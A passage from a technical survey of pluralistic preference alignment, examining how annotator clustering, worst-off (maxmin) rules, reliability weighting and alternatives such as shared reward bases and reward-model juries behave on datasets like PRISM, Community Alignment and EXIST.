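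Whether this is a loss depends on what the ratio measures. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the lenient ratings as less reliable. But PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts, and a theme such as self-harm may contain both. Someone who rates each of those prompts by its severity has a higher variance within the theme than someone who rates them all at 90, so some of the raters who look inconsistent may be making finer distinctions.

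Inconsistency varied smoothly across raters, with no separate group of bad ones, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. Any cutoff would therefore be a judgement about how much inconsistency to allow.

Methods that estimate an annotator's reliability from agreement with other people are riskier for minorities. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has one hidden true preference, and uses EM to estimate these preferences together with each annotator's probability of reporting them correctly. Training then weights comparisons by how much reliable annotators agree, from half weight for an even split to almost full weight for consensus.

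If an annotator prefers the opposite response to everyone else on every comparison, the method infers that they always report the wrong answer and gives them a reliability score close to zero. Because their answers are predictable, the method also learns to reverse them, so it counts a choice of response b as evidence that the true preference is a. The annotator's consistent dissent therefore ends up supporting the majority, even though the researchers say that the hidden preference isn't meant to be an objectively correct answer.

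Dropping annotators who disagree with the majority is a simpler filter with a similar effect. In the sexism study from the previous section, the cluster of 49 English annotators who labelled the most texts as sexist also agreed least with the overall majority, according to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*. This filter would remove that cluster first, although its members may just have a broader idea of what counts as sexist.

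### Remedies and their limits

Soft assignment with size weights handles the example with five comparisons better than unweighted hard assignment. A person who picked three detailed answers has a 21% probability of belonging to the minority, compared with 59% for four and 88% for five. Members of the minority supply only 43% of the weight in their cluster's model. As in the earlier example with 100 annotators, the weights account for this mixing if the models and mixture weights are right, but soft assignment doesn't correct a bad starting point.

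If the developer needs a definite list of members and assigns each person to their most likely cluster, the minority cluster contains only people who picked four or five detailed answers. About 66% of them belong to the minority, but the cluster leaves out 47% of the minority.

The standard remedy for local optima is to run EM from several starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. If a start has only a 4.8% chance of drawing one annotator from each of the three groups, a developer needs 61 starts for a 95% chance of at least one such draw. At 15 minutes per DPO run, with three clusters and five EM iterations, 61 starts take about 230 hours on eight graphics processors. Choosing the starting point carefully, for example by first clustering the annotators' vectors, takes less compute. The solution with the highest likelihood can also leave out a small group, as can happen when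 a developer uses likelihood to choose $K$.

Instead of choosing one clustering, a developer can average the worst-off objective over $S$ of them, obtained from different starts or resampled data:

$$\max_\pi\; \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\min_k R^{(s)}_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $R^{(s)}_k$ is the reward of cluster $k$ in clustering $s$. Clusters don't need to be matched between runs, because each run contributes only its minimum. One annotator's move in one run now has little effect on the policy. But a minority that gets its own cluster in only 5% of the runs affects only 5% of the terms. The developer could instead take the minimum over all clusters from all runs, which would protect any group that some run found, but also any cluster that arose by chance. Twenty runs of five clusters give 100 estimates. If each has a standard error of 0.2 and every cluster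 is equally well off, the lowest estimate could be as much as 0.5 too low on average.

A minimum cluster size keeps a few noisy annotators from having too much influence on the rule, but it also leaves any group below the threshold unprotected, even if its preferences are real. It does not guarantee good clusters either, since the "minority" cluster in the example contains 23% of annotators and would pass almost any size requirement.

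Repeating questions can distinguish careless annotators from consistent dissenters, but it adds to the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They also say that judging one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. At a 5–8% repeat rate, each annotator must answer roughly 200 to 400 questions, far more than most volunteers or survey participants do.

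Even 20 repeats reveal only strong preferences. Someone who picks their favoured response 90% of the time gives the same answer twice 82% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from the 50% expected from random clicking. Someone who picks it 70% of the time, like the annotators in the example, repeats their answer 58% of the time, and telling 58% from 50% reliably takes more than 300 repeats. Filtering on repeated answers would therefore remove many people with mild preferences, and a minority group with mild preferences could disappear.

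Repeating questions also doesn't identify annotators who consistently interpret them differently than the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who understand "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each reading could produce a cluster that passes every stability test. A worst-off rule would then treat a difference in how people understood the instructions as a difference in what they want.

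## Whether real annotators form clusters

In most experiments so far, researchers simulated the annotators and built the groups themselves. Real people might instead differ by degrees, with no natural boundaries between types. K-means and EM return $K$ clusters either way, so finding clusters is not evidence that types exist. Better evidence would be a gap in the distribution of preferences, or cluster models that predict people's new choices more accurately than a pooled model does.

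### Two groups of summary raters

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* tests preference prediction on the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers kept the 40 workers who appear in both the training and the test split and who made about 78,500 training comparisons, nearly 2,000 each. They used GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, to learn a vector of 16 numbers for each of 21 workers, sorted these workers into two groups by their vectors, and fitted a reward model to each group. On held-out choices, the pooled model identified the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models 53.2% and 52.7%.

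Random guessing would score 50%, so the pooled model had learned very little about summaries and is a weak baseline. The researchers give no error bars. If the 21 workers supplied about half of the 78,500 comparisons, and 30% of those went into the test set, each group had roughly 6,000 test choices. The standard error of each group's accuracy would then be about 0.65 points, compared with gains of 0.6 and 1.1 points.

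Two missing comparisons matter more than the error bars. The researchers did not score the pooled model on each group separately, so group 1 may just contain workers whose choices are easier to predict. They also did not try two random groups, which would show whether the sorting helped. The vectors were about as similar to each other as random vectors would be. The researchers call the work preliminary, and 21 people with the same tastes could have produced these numbers.

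Park and colleagues found a clearer gain from clustering on comparisons of the same kind, but they had only five workers, so using two clusters was close to giving each worker a personal model.

### How readily people call a text sexist

The annotators in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* are far more numerous, but each made fewer judgements. In the EXIST 2024 dataset, 348 people labelled English tweets and 390 labelled Spanish ones, at about 57 tweets each. The researchers described each annotator by three numbers: the share of tweets they called sexist, how often they agreed with the majority, and the entropy of their labels, which measures how evenly they split between yes and no. The third number follows from the first, so the annotators really vary in only two ways. K-means with $K=3$ gave these clusters:

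| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: annotators | 75 | 224 | 49 |
| English: average share called sexist | 22% | 44% | 64% |
| Spanish: annotators | 67 | 234 | 89 |
| Spanish: average share called sexist | 27% | 47% | 68% |

In both languages, a large middle cluster lies roughly midway between two smaller ones. K-means would produce the same pattern by dividing a single continuous range of strictness. The silhouette score of 0.43 for English does not rule this out, because if people were spread evenly along a line and k-means cut the line in half, the average score would be about 0.6.

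The way the organisers assigned tweets makes the cluster boundaries even less certain. Each team of six annotators labelled a separate set of tweets, so a person with a high rate may have received more sexist tweets. A rate measured from 57 labels also has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Neither effect could produce the 42-point difference between the outer English clusters, so people do differ in strictness, but either can move someone near a boundary into another cluster.

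The same researchers showed that cluster-specific training can make clusters that differ only in degree look different in kind. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 mini for each English cluster. After supervised training, the three models called 21%, 43% and 65% of test tweets sexist, close to the rates of the annotators in their clusters. The researchers then applied DPO, using only tweets on which the clusters' majorities disagreed. The most lenient model fell to 1.5% and the strictest rose to 95.3%. The same thing happened in Spanish and with a second language model, Qwen3 8B, and a fivefold increase in $\beta$ did not prevent it on the English data.

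Training only on pairs that the clusters disagree about leaves out everything they have in common, which can exaggerate their differences. EM-DPO trains on all comparisons, so it should exaggerate less. Any exaggeration still matters for minimax regret, which measures each cluster's loss relative to that cluster's own policy. If the policy is more extreme than the people in the cluster, the regret will be exaggerated too.

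### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis is an online platform where participants vote on each other's statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how the government of Taiwan used it to gather public views on regulating Uber. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic used it to collect principles for a language model from about 1,000 Americans.

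Polis arranges the votes in a table of people by statements. Principal components analysis then reduces each person's votes to two coordinates, chosen to keep as much of the variation as possible, and k-means groups the resulting points. In Anthropic's project this gave two opinion groups. To select principles, the researchers scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group } g)$$

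The score multiplies the groups' approval rates. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other accept a statement, it scores 0.18, but if 60% of each group accept it, it scores 0.36. The product ranks statements as Nash welfare does with equal weights on the groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. Unlike Bradley-Terry rewards, approval rates have a natural zero, so their product doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

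The two groups are weak evidence that there are distinct types of people. The two coordinates keep only the main disagreements, and k-means would also have split a continuous cloud of points into two groups. The votes are also on general principles, and may not predict which answers people prefer.

### Personal reward terms in PRISM and Community Alignment

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether knowing who made a choice helps to predict it. They write the reward of user $u$ as

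$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

where $e(x,y)$ is a list of features that an existing reward model computes for a response, and $V$ holds a small number of reward directions that all users share. The weights $\bar w$ are common to everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the user's personal deviation. A cluster model is a special case in which all members of a cluster have the same deviation. If personal deviations don't improve predictions, clusters built on the same features probably won't either.

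They applied the method to 1,029 people in PRISM and to 200 users of Community Alignment, a newer dataset that also records who made each choice. The Community Alignment users worked in English and supplied a median of 225 pairs each. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that annotators in this dataset pick one response out of four and leave the others unranked. Each choice can therefore yield three pairs with the same winner, so 225 pairs may come from about 75 choices and carry less information than their number suggests.

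On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the fitted model predicted 67%. Setting every user's $\delta_u$ to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, with a spread of 0.2 points across runs. Users with at least 250 pairs gained nothing from $\delta_u$ either, although there were only 37 of them. When the researchers learned $\delta_u$ for new users from five pairs each, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

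This null result could mean the method cannot detect differences between people. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data by altering the features of the responses. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to about 0.83, while a single direction for everyone reached only 0.57. So the method would probably have found two large groups in PRISM if they had disagreed that strongly on something the features capture.

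The data could still contain smaller or subtler groups. If a group with 1% of users gained 20 points of accuracy from its own reward, overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, no more than the spread across runs. A preference that is not a weighted sum of this reward model's features would also go undetected, and about a third of held-out choices remain unexplained. Restricting the sample to English may also have removed some cultural differences.

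Other work on PRISM also finds that personal information adds little. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, predicted how 1,307 participants ordered responses in conversations held out from training. Their basic pooled model got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding the most useful kind of personal information raised this by 0.13 points, while using a more flexible pooled model raised it by 1.11. They also cite *PRISM-X* (2026), which re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later and found only marginal gains from fine-tuning on an individual's own data.

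Small gains don't mean that people are alike, because there may be too little data per person to show how they differ. A PRISM participant contributes at most 50 instances, which *Drift* (2025) describes as too few to build a reliable reward model for one person.

### Types or a continuous spread

The survey behind Community Alignment shows more directly how preferences are distributed. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and picked one of four responses to each. For most requests, two responses were at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as religious and traditional versus secular, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The researchers scored the two opposing responses 0 and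 1 and the balanced one 0.5, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

The scores formed a single peak near "balanced" with a wide spread around it. Every country had many people on each side of both dimensions. The scores look like a continuum, and country boundaries don't seem to separate types.

A single peak is weaker evidence against types than it appears, because each score averages only a few choices. About 70% of the requests concerned these two dimensions, so each participant made about seven choices on each. Suppose half the population picks the traditional response 50% of the time and each of the other two responses 25% of the time, while the other half has the mirror-image probabilities. The two halves would have average scores of 0.375 and 0.625, and chance would give each person's score a standard deviation of about 0.16. Two equal bell curves merge into one peak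 when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, and these are 1.6 apart. The survey therefore rules out sharply opposed groups, but the population could still contain two moderately different ones.

Chen and colleagues found a similar spread in a stylistic preference, the weight each PRISM participant gives to response length. They estimated these weights by comparing answers to the same prompt. On a standardised scale, the average weight was 0.23, so people tended to rate longer answers higher. The standard deviation across participants was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers.

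The normal distribution is an assumption of their statistical model, so the estimate can't show whether that 9% is a separate group or the end of a continuum. *MixDPO* (2026) also assumes a continuous distribution of preference strength. Showing that types exist would take repeated, precise measurements of individuals, which PRISM doesn't have. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. At that correlation, splitting participants at the median in each half would put about 51% of them on the same side both times, compared with 50% by chance.

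If preferences are continuous, the choice of $K$ determines where they are divided. Suppose they follow a normal distribution along one line. With two k-means clusters, each cluster's average lies 0.8 standard deviations from the population average. With three, each outer cluster holds 27% of people and its average lies 1.2 standard deviations out. With four, the figures are 16% and 1.5. A worst-off rule would then protect the average of one tail of the distribution, and a developer who raised $K$ would make that tail smaller and more extreme without discovering any new type of person.

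### How far clusters match recorded traits

The sexism study has the clearest measurement of how well discovered clusters match annotators' traits. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect match, was highest for ethnicity, at 0.13, and below 0.07 for gender and age. The researchers tested one trait at a time, which could miss groups defined by two traits together.

Combinations of demographic traits seem to matter for some judgements. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) examines people who rated images for safety. Average agreement was low, at 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who shared an age group, a gender or an ethnicity did not form cohesive groups, but several combinations of age and ethnicity did. On other judgements, demographic traits seem to make little difference. In *Evaluating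 Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose between two actions, and the tendency to pick an action that expressed a given trait was consistent across all recorded demographic groups.

Like both of these studies, *GRASP* (2023) starts from recorded groups. It analyses DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. In its DICES-350 part, 104 raters judged the same 350 conversations, with roughly equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports that about 60% of the ratings were "safe" and 33% "unsafe". No published analysis seems to have clustered the DICES raters by their ratings, though one may exist. DICES-350 would suit such a test well because every rater judged every conversation, so differences in what raters saw could not create clusters, as they could in the tweet data.

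Some researchers cluster first and look at annotators' traits afterwards. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) does this because grouping by traits often puts people who disagree in the same group. The traits found afterwards are easy to overinterpret. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) ran k-means on learned annotator vectors and described each cluster by its most common age, income, education, politics and so on. As the paper notes, these values need not come from any one person. A cluster could be described as middle-aged, conservative and degree-holding even if none of its members is all three, and if most annotators are middle-aged, most clusters will be described that way too.

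On PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that adding demographic and experience measures lowered prediction accuracy by 0.55 points. Kirk and colleagues found regional differences in model rankings, which is evidence that preferences are related to region, but the data become thin when split this way. A follow-up, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), relied on only 30 comparisons to try to explain why participants born in one region liked a particular model.

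### What divides people when traits do not

In PRISM, the features most strongly associated with ratings mostly concern presentation. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 responses, rated on a 100-point scale. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points. The same increase went with 3.7 more points for relevance to the prompt, 1.9 more for lists and headings, and 2.1 fewer for the language of refusals and disclaimers. People differed most in how much weight they gave to length, followed by refusals.

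Preferences also depend on the topic. In conversations about controversial subjects, longer answers received a larger bonus and refusals a smaller penalty. For most features, a person's weights varied at least as much between conversations as between people, so the same participant may belong to different clusters in different conversations.

Participants' written comments on their conversations support the finding on length. Counting only explicit requests, at least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at some point and at least 24% asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. How participants had ranked priorities such as factuality or safety in an earlier survey did not reliably predict how they weighed length.

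Similar dimensions appear in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), where the directions that separate users have labels such as "conversational & natural" and "direct & structured". A language model wrote the labels after reading ten comparisons for each direction. It was told to describe what drove the choices, so it would probably have produced a plausible theme for almost any ten comparisons.

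Style may dominate because the responses on offer differed in style. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the same requests as their survey participants. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of participants' scores. When the researchers drew four responses from one model, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Annotators who want a traditional answer but never see one can't reveal that preference, however many comparisons they make, though they can still reveal that they like short answers.

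To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ask one model for four responses that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and they used the method to build Community Alignment. Length barely predicts choices in that dataset. Eldagla and colleagues report that picking the response with more words matches people's choices 50.8% of the time. So what divides annotators depends partly on how the developer generates the responses. But more varied responses didn't make individual differences predictable, since personal reward terms failed on Community Alignment too.

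### Which minority gets a cluster

Clustering favours differences that show up in every comparison over differences that matter only on some subjects. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer short answers to every prompt, and 20% are religious and want answers that acknowledge their faith when someone is grieving or facing a moral choice. Prompts about grief or moral choices make up 5% of the data, the two traits are independent, and the developer sets $K=2$.

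By the earlier formula for merging two types, separating groups with shares $s$ and $1-s$ improves the fit roughly in proportion to

$$s(1-s)\, f\, d^2$$

where $f$ is the share of comparisons on which they differ and $d$ is the difference between their reward gaps. The improvement is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1 = 0.21$ times $d^2$ for length and $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.008$ times $d^2$ for religion. The religious annotators would get a cluster only if their difference from everyone else were more than five times as large as the difference over length. In practice it would have to be larger still, because the logistic curve flattens and strong preferences add less to the fit.

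The two clusters would then be people who like short answers and people who like long ones. Religious people would make up 20% of each cluster, as they do of the whole population, so neither cluster's reward would represent them better than a pooled reward model would. If the policy wrote long answers, the maxmin rule would count the short-answer cluster as worst off and train the policy to write shorter ones. The training would work as designed, and the developer could report that the worst-off group's reward had risen, but the religious minority would not have benefited.

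A developer can reduce this effect by estimating a weight on length for each annotator and clustering on what remains. But Chen and colleagues found, without having predicted it, that participants who cared more about a model reflecting their values rewarded length less, so removing the effect of length could also remove part of a real difference in values.

### Whether preferences are what should count

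One could reply that the rule is right to protect people who like short answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that traits such as age or country show who belongs to a group, but only people's judgements show what they want. Judgements also let the model treat two groups alike when they want the same things, whereas a developer who starts from traits may train in differences that the members don't have. If most members of an ethnic minority want what the majority wants, a reward model for "the minority" serves a stereotype. On this view, anyone the model serves badly has a claim to better service for that reason alone.

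*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that someone who wants a short definition and someone who wants a worked example don't disagree about quality, and that averaging their preferences serves neither well. This supports personal models more than clusters. The paper illustrates the argument with a drawing of users in distinct groups and a pooled reward in the empty space between them. The drawing isn't a measurement of real users, and if preferences have a single peak, the average lies where most people are. Gârbacea also stresses that the same person wants different answers under time pressure than when exploring an idea, which is hard to reconcile with fixed membership in one group.

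However, the worst-off rule gets its moral appeal from cases of disadvantage, and Chakraborty and colleagues motivated it with race, age and gender. A rule that uses only rewards can't distinguish a person who likes brief answers from someone whose religion or dialect the model handles badly. The first can add "keep it short" to a request and lose little, while the second may have no such easy fix and may meet the same treatment elsewhere.

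Philosophers call a similar difficulty the problem of expensive tastes. If society must equalise how satisfied people are, someone who is hard to please can claim more resources than everyone else. Similarly, the maxmin rule allows large losses for other clusters in exchange for a small gain to the cluster with the lowest reward, whether that reward is low because of neglect or demanding tastes.

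Choices are also imperfect evidence of what people want. They depend on which responses the developer offered, and Ghafouri and colleagues showed that people sometimes rate the same exchange very differently on two occasions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues more generally that the way feedback is collected limits how informative it can be.

Demographic traits offer another way to decide whose preferences count. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies sortition, the selection of representative panels by lottery, to the demographic data on PRISM's raters. This corrects for groups missing from the annotator pool, but it doesn't protect a group that has its proper share of raters and still loses every vote, which the worst-off rule is meant to do.

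Annotators' choices are a better guide than their traits to what a group wants, because traits predict individual preferences poorly. Traits are still useful for judging whether a group's low reward reflects a social disadvantage. Where a dataset records both, as PRISM does, a developer could fit clusters to the choices and then check how well the final policy serves each recorded group. This check needs enough choices from each group to score the policy reliably, so it would require a much larger dataset for a small religious minority than for women or people over 55.

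## Methods that reduce the dependence on clusters

The maxmin rule protects the worst-off cluster, so its effect depends on the number of clusters $K$, the zero point of each cluster's rewards, and whether a second run would group the same people together. Some alternatives keep groups but change how their data enter training. Others model individual people or single responses instead of groups. Each alternative has its own parameter that plays much the same role as $K$.

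### Groups that share reward functions

A small cluster gets an inaccurate reward model because it has few comparisons to fit one. *SharedRep-RLHF* addresses this by writing the reward of each group $u$ as a weighted average of $B$ reward functions that all groups share:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ub}\,\rho_b(x,y),\qquad w_{ub}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{b} w_{ub}=1$$

Each shared function $\rho_b$ is a weighted sum of the same fixed features. Everyone's comparisons help fit the shared functions, and a group's own comparisons determine its $B$ weights. The maxmin objective is then applied to the resulting group rewards as before, and the zero points of the raw rewards are still arbitrary. The developer has to know who belongs to each group or run a clustering algorithm first.

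Sharing reward functions across groups reduces the data needed when there are many groups. With ten groups and 100 features, separate linear reward models need 1,000 parameters, while three shared functions and each group's weights on them need 330 in total. For a group with 2% of the comparisons, the model then has to estimate three weights instead of 100.

The researchers make a stronger claim in their main lemma, that every group's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ however few comparisons the group made itself, where $N$ counts everyone's comparisons. This can't hold in general, because a group that made no comparisons could have any weights. The proof adds up each group's error over that group's own comparisons, then treats the total as if it covered everyone's comparisons.

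The experiments have only two groups, so with $B=2$ the shared functions impose no restriction, because one can be the first group's reward and the other the second group's. If the features are fixed, the best fit is therefore the same pair of rewards that separate models would find. Any improvement over separate models has to come from something else, such as gradient training moving both groups' rewards together in its early stages.

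Results improved on two tasks. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In a task with school maths problems, both groups gave 20% weight to correct answers, but the majority otherwise wanted brevity and the minority wanted elaborate, question-led reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score under its true reward. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

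| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On reviews, the shared model is ahead at every minority share, and its lead is largest when the minority is smallest. On maths, it is behind at 15% and 20%. The MaxMin-RLHF scores for maths fluctuate as the minority share grows, by far more than the reported errors of about 0.003. Those errors probably leave out differences between training runs, which would make the maths comparison much less certain than it looks.

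A third test, on chatbot dialogues, had a majority that cared mostly about harmlessness and a minority that cared only about helpfulness. The majority had the lower scores, so a maxmin rule should have helped it. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, which the researchers count in its favour. But the majority's score was −0.329, against −0.119 under MaxMin-RLHF.

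Choosing $B$ raises the same problem as choosing $K$. On reviews, $B=32$ gave the minority its best scores at both minority shares tested, but the researchers reported results for $B=2$, which balanced the two groups better. They could compare these values because they had written the groups' true rewards themselves, but a developer with real annotators wouldn't have those rewards to compare against.

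### Training on the worst group's loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. They add a label for the annotator's group to each prompt and train the policy directly with DPO, on whichever group it currently predicts worst:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_{g}\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. The developer supplies the groups, which could be nationalities, company teams or even topics. In each step the algorithm draws a comparison at random, raises its group's weight according to the loss on that comparison, and updates the policy with the weighted gradient. A group with 3% of the data is drawn 3% of the time, but the algorithm multiplies its loss and gradient by about 33, so on average the group's size doesn't affect the updates.

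There are no clusters to recover, so assignments can't be unstable. The zero-point problem also disappears, because the loss depends only on the gap between two responses to the same prompt. But the lowest achievable average loss differs between groups. On a given pair, it is 0.33 for a group that picks one response 90% of the time, 0.61 for a group that picks it 70% of the time, and 0.69 for a group that clicks at random.

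The worst-group rule favours the group whose choices are hardest to predict, even when no policy could serve that group better. Before training, the policy equals the reference model and gives every choice a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.69 for every group. If one careless group chooses at random, no policy can lower the maximum loss below 0.69, and the untrained model is a solution. In practice, training would still lower the other groups' losses while they have some weight, but this does not improve the objective. Subtracting the lowest loss achievable for each group would fix the problem. The result is a form of regret, and estimating it requires a separate model for each group.

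Group labels also change what the worst-case rule does. A policy that sees the label can answer each group differently, so in principle it can serve all of them at once. Ramesh and colleagues use this to prove that the ideal policy for the worst group is the same as the ideal policy without a worst-case rule. The rule matters only because data and model capacity are limited, and it directs both towards the groups the model has learned least well. A user benefits only if they belong to a listed group and the model knows which one.

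Ramesh and colleagues report that, on global opinion data, the method lowered the loss of the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences between groups compared with ordinary training. They acknowledge that a worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the worst-case and average objectives. The developer must still choose the number of groups. Grouping by country protects the worst-predicted country, while dividing each country by age group protects a smaller set of people but makes the loss noisier.

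### A position for each person

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula with $B$ shared functions to individuals. The developer fits each annotator's own weights together with the shared functions under the Bradley-Terry model. The training loss averages over each person's comparisons first, so someone who labelled 500 pairs counts no more than someone who labelled 20. For a new user, the developer freezes the functions and fits only the $B$ weights.

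Hard clustering is the special case of LoRe in which each person puts all their weight on a single reward function. LoRe also lets people spread their weight over several functions, which suits the continuous variation in tastes that surveys suggest. This makes unstable assignments less of a problem. If a few choices change for someone midway between two types, their weights shift only slightly, whereas a hard assignment could switch from one type to the other.

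The method predicts what individuals want but protects nobody until the developer adds a rule for combining them. Under a policy $\pi$, person $i$'s expected reward is

$$R_i(\pi)=\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(\pi)$$

where $R_b(\pi)$ is the average score from shared function $b$. A weighted average is never below its smallest term, so nobody's reward is lower than $\min_b R_b(\pi)$. If the population includes someone at each extreme, with all their weight on one function, then protecting the worst-off person means applying the maxmin rule to the $B$ functions. The shared functions have taken the place of the clusters.

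The data don't uniquely determine the shared reward functions. Suppose $B=2$ and everyone's weight on the first function lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing the two functions with a 75:25 mixture and a 25:75 mixture of them, and rescaling everyone's weights to run from 0 to 1, would predict exactly the same choices. The lowest function score could then be quite different. Taking the minimum over annotators instead avoids this ambiguity but brings back sensitivity to noise. With 1,000 equally well-off people, the lowest of the noisy estimates is on average 3.2 standard errors too low, compared with 1.5 for ten clusters. Each shared function also has an arbitrary zero point, which affects the rewards of the people who give it weight.

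Requiring non-negative weights also limits which preferences the model can represent. If one function rewards answers with religious content and no function rewards its absence, the model can't represent someone who dislikes such answers. A small group with reversed tastes needs its own function, and a fit with small $B$ is unlikely to learn one for so few people.

Bose and colleagues report that their model predicts better than earlier personalised methods on several datasets, including for users absent from training. Evidence from real annotators is less encouraging. Eldagla and colleagues tested personal reward terms, a close relative of this model, and found no reliable improvement on PRISM or Community Alignment. A shared basis can still describe a population well, but a jury or a worst-off rule needs accurate individual weights.

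### A jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses LoRe-style personal reward models as voters. A language model generates several answers, a jury of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As society's values change, the developer asks new people some of the original questions, fits their weights on the existing reward functions, and adds the resulting models to the pool of jurors.

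Because each juror submits only a ranking, the zero point and scale of their rewards don't affect the outcome, which avoids the problem that made raw maxmin arbitrary. But a ranking doesn't show whether a juror finds the winner slightly disappointing or intolerable, and a worst-off rule needs that information. Protection for the worst-off therefore depends on the voting rule and on who sits on the jury.

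Freedman demonstrates the method on simulated people from three centuries. Six moral dimensions, including care, equality, authority and purity, serve as the shared functions. A typical sixteenth-century juror values authority at 1.2 and equality at −1.0, while a typical twenty-first-century juror values them at −0.4 and 1.2. Freedman allows negative weights to accommodate such values. Reward models fitted to these simulated people ranked 86–91% of response pairs in the same order as the true rewards. The model started with the right six dimensions, so the test doesn't show whether a developer could discover them.

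Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, with each jury randomly drawn 200 times. The table shows which response, by number, won most often. Plurality counts first-place votes, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes. Borda counts how many rivals each response outranks on the ballots, and Copeland counts how many rivals each response beats in head-to-head majority votes.

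| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury: plurality, instant runoff | Mixed jury: Borda, Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (1 under Borda) | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury chose the sixteenth century's answer under two rules and the twentieth century's under the other two. The twenty-first century's answer never won, although a third of the jurors came from that century. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the mixed jury's usual winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of the draws. Using juries replaces the instability of clusters with instability from the draw of jurors, but a larger jury reduces this instability and a developer can detect it by drawing again.

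Freedman bounds how far a jury's values can lie from the population's. The part of the bound due to sampling shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(B-1)}$ for $n$ jurors when the number of dimensions $B$ is at least 4. Halving that part takes about 32 times as many jurors with six dimensions and about 1,000 times as many with eleven. A developer who adds dimensions to capture a minority's concerns therefore needs many more jurors to represent everyone along them.

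### Reward functions that match the votes

Fitting personal weights requires annotator identifiers. Pairwise calibration, a method from Halpern and colleagues, requires only several votes on each pair. It fits the small set of weighted reward functions described earlier so that, on each pair, the weighted share of functions preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

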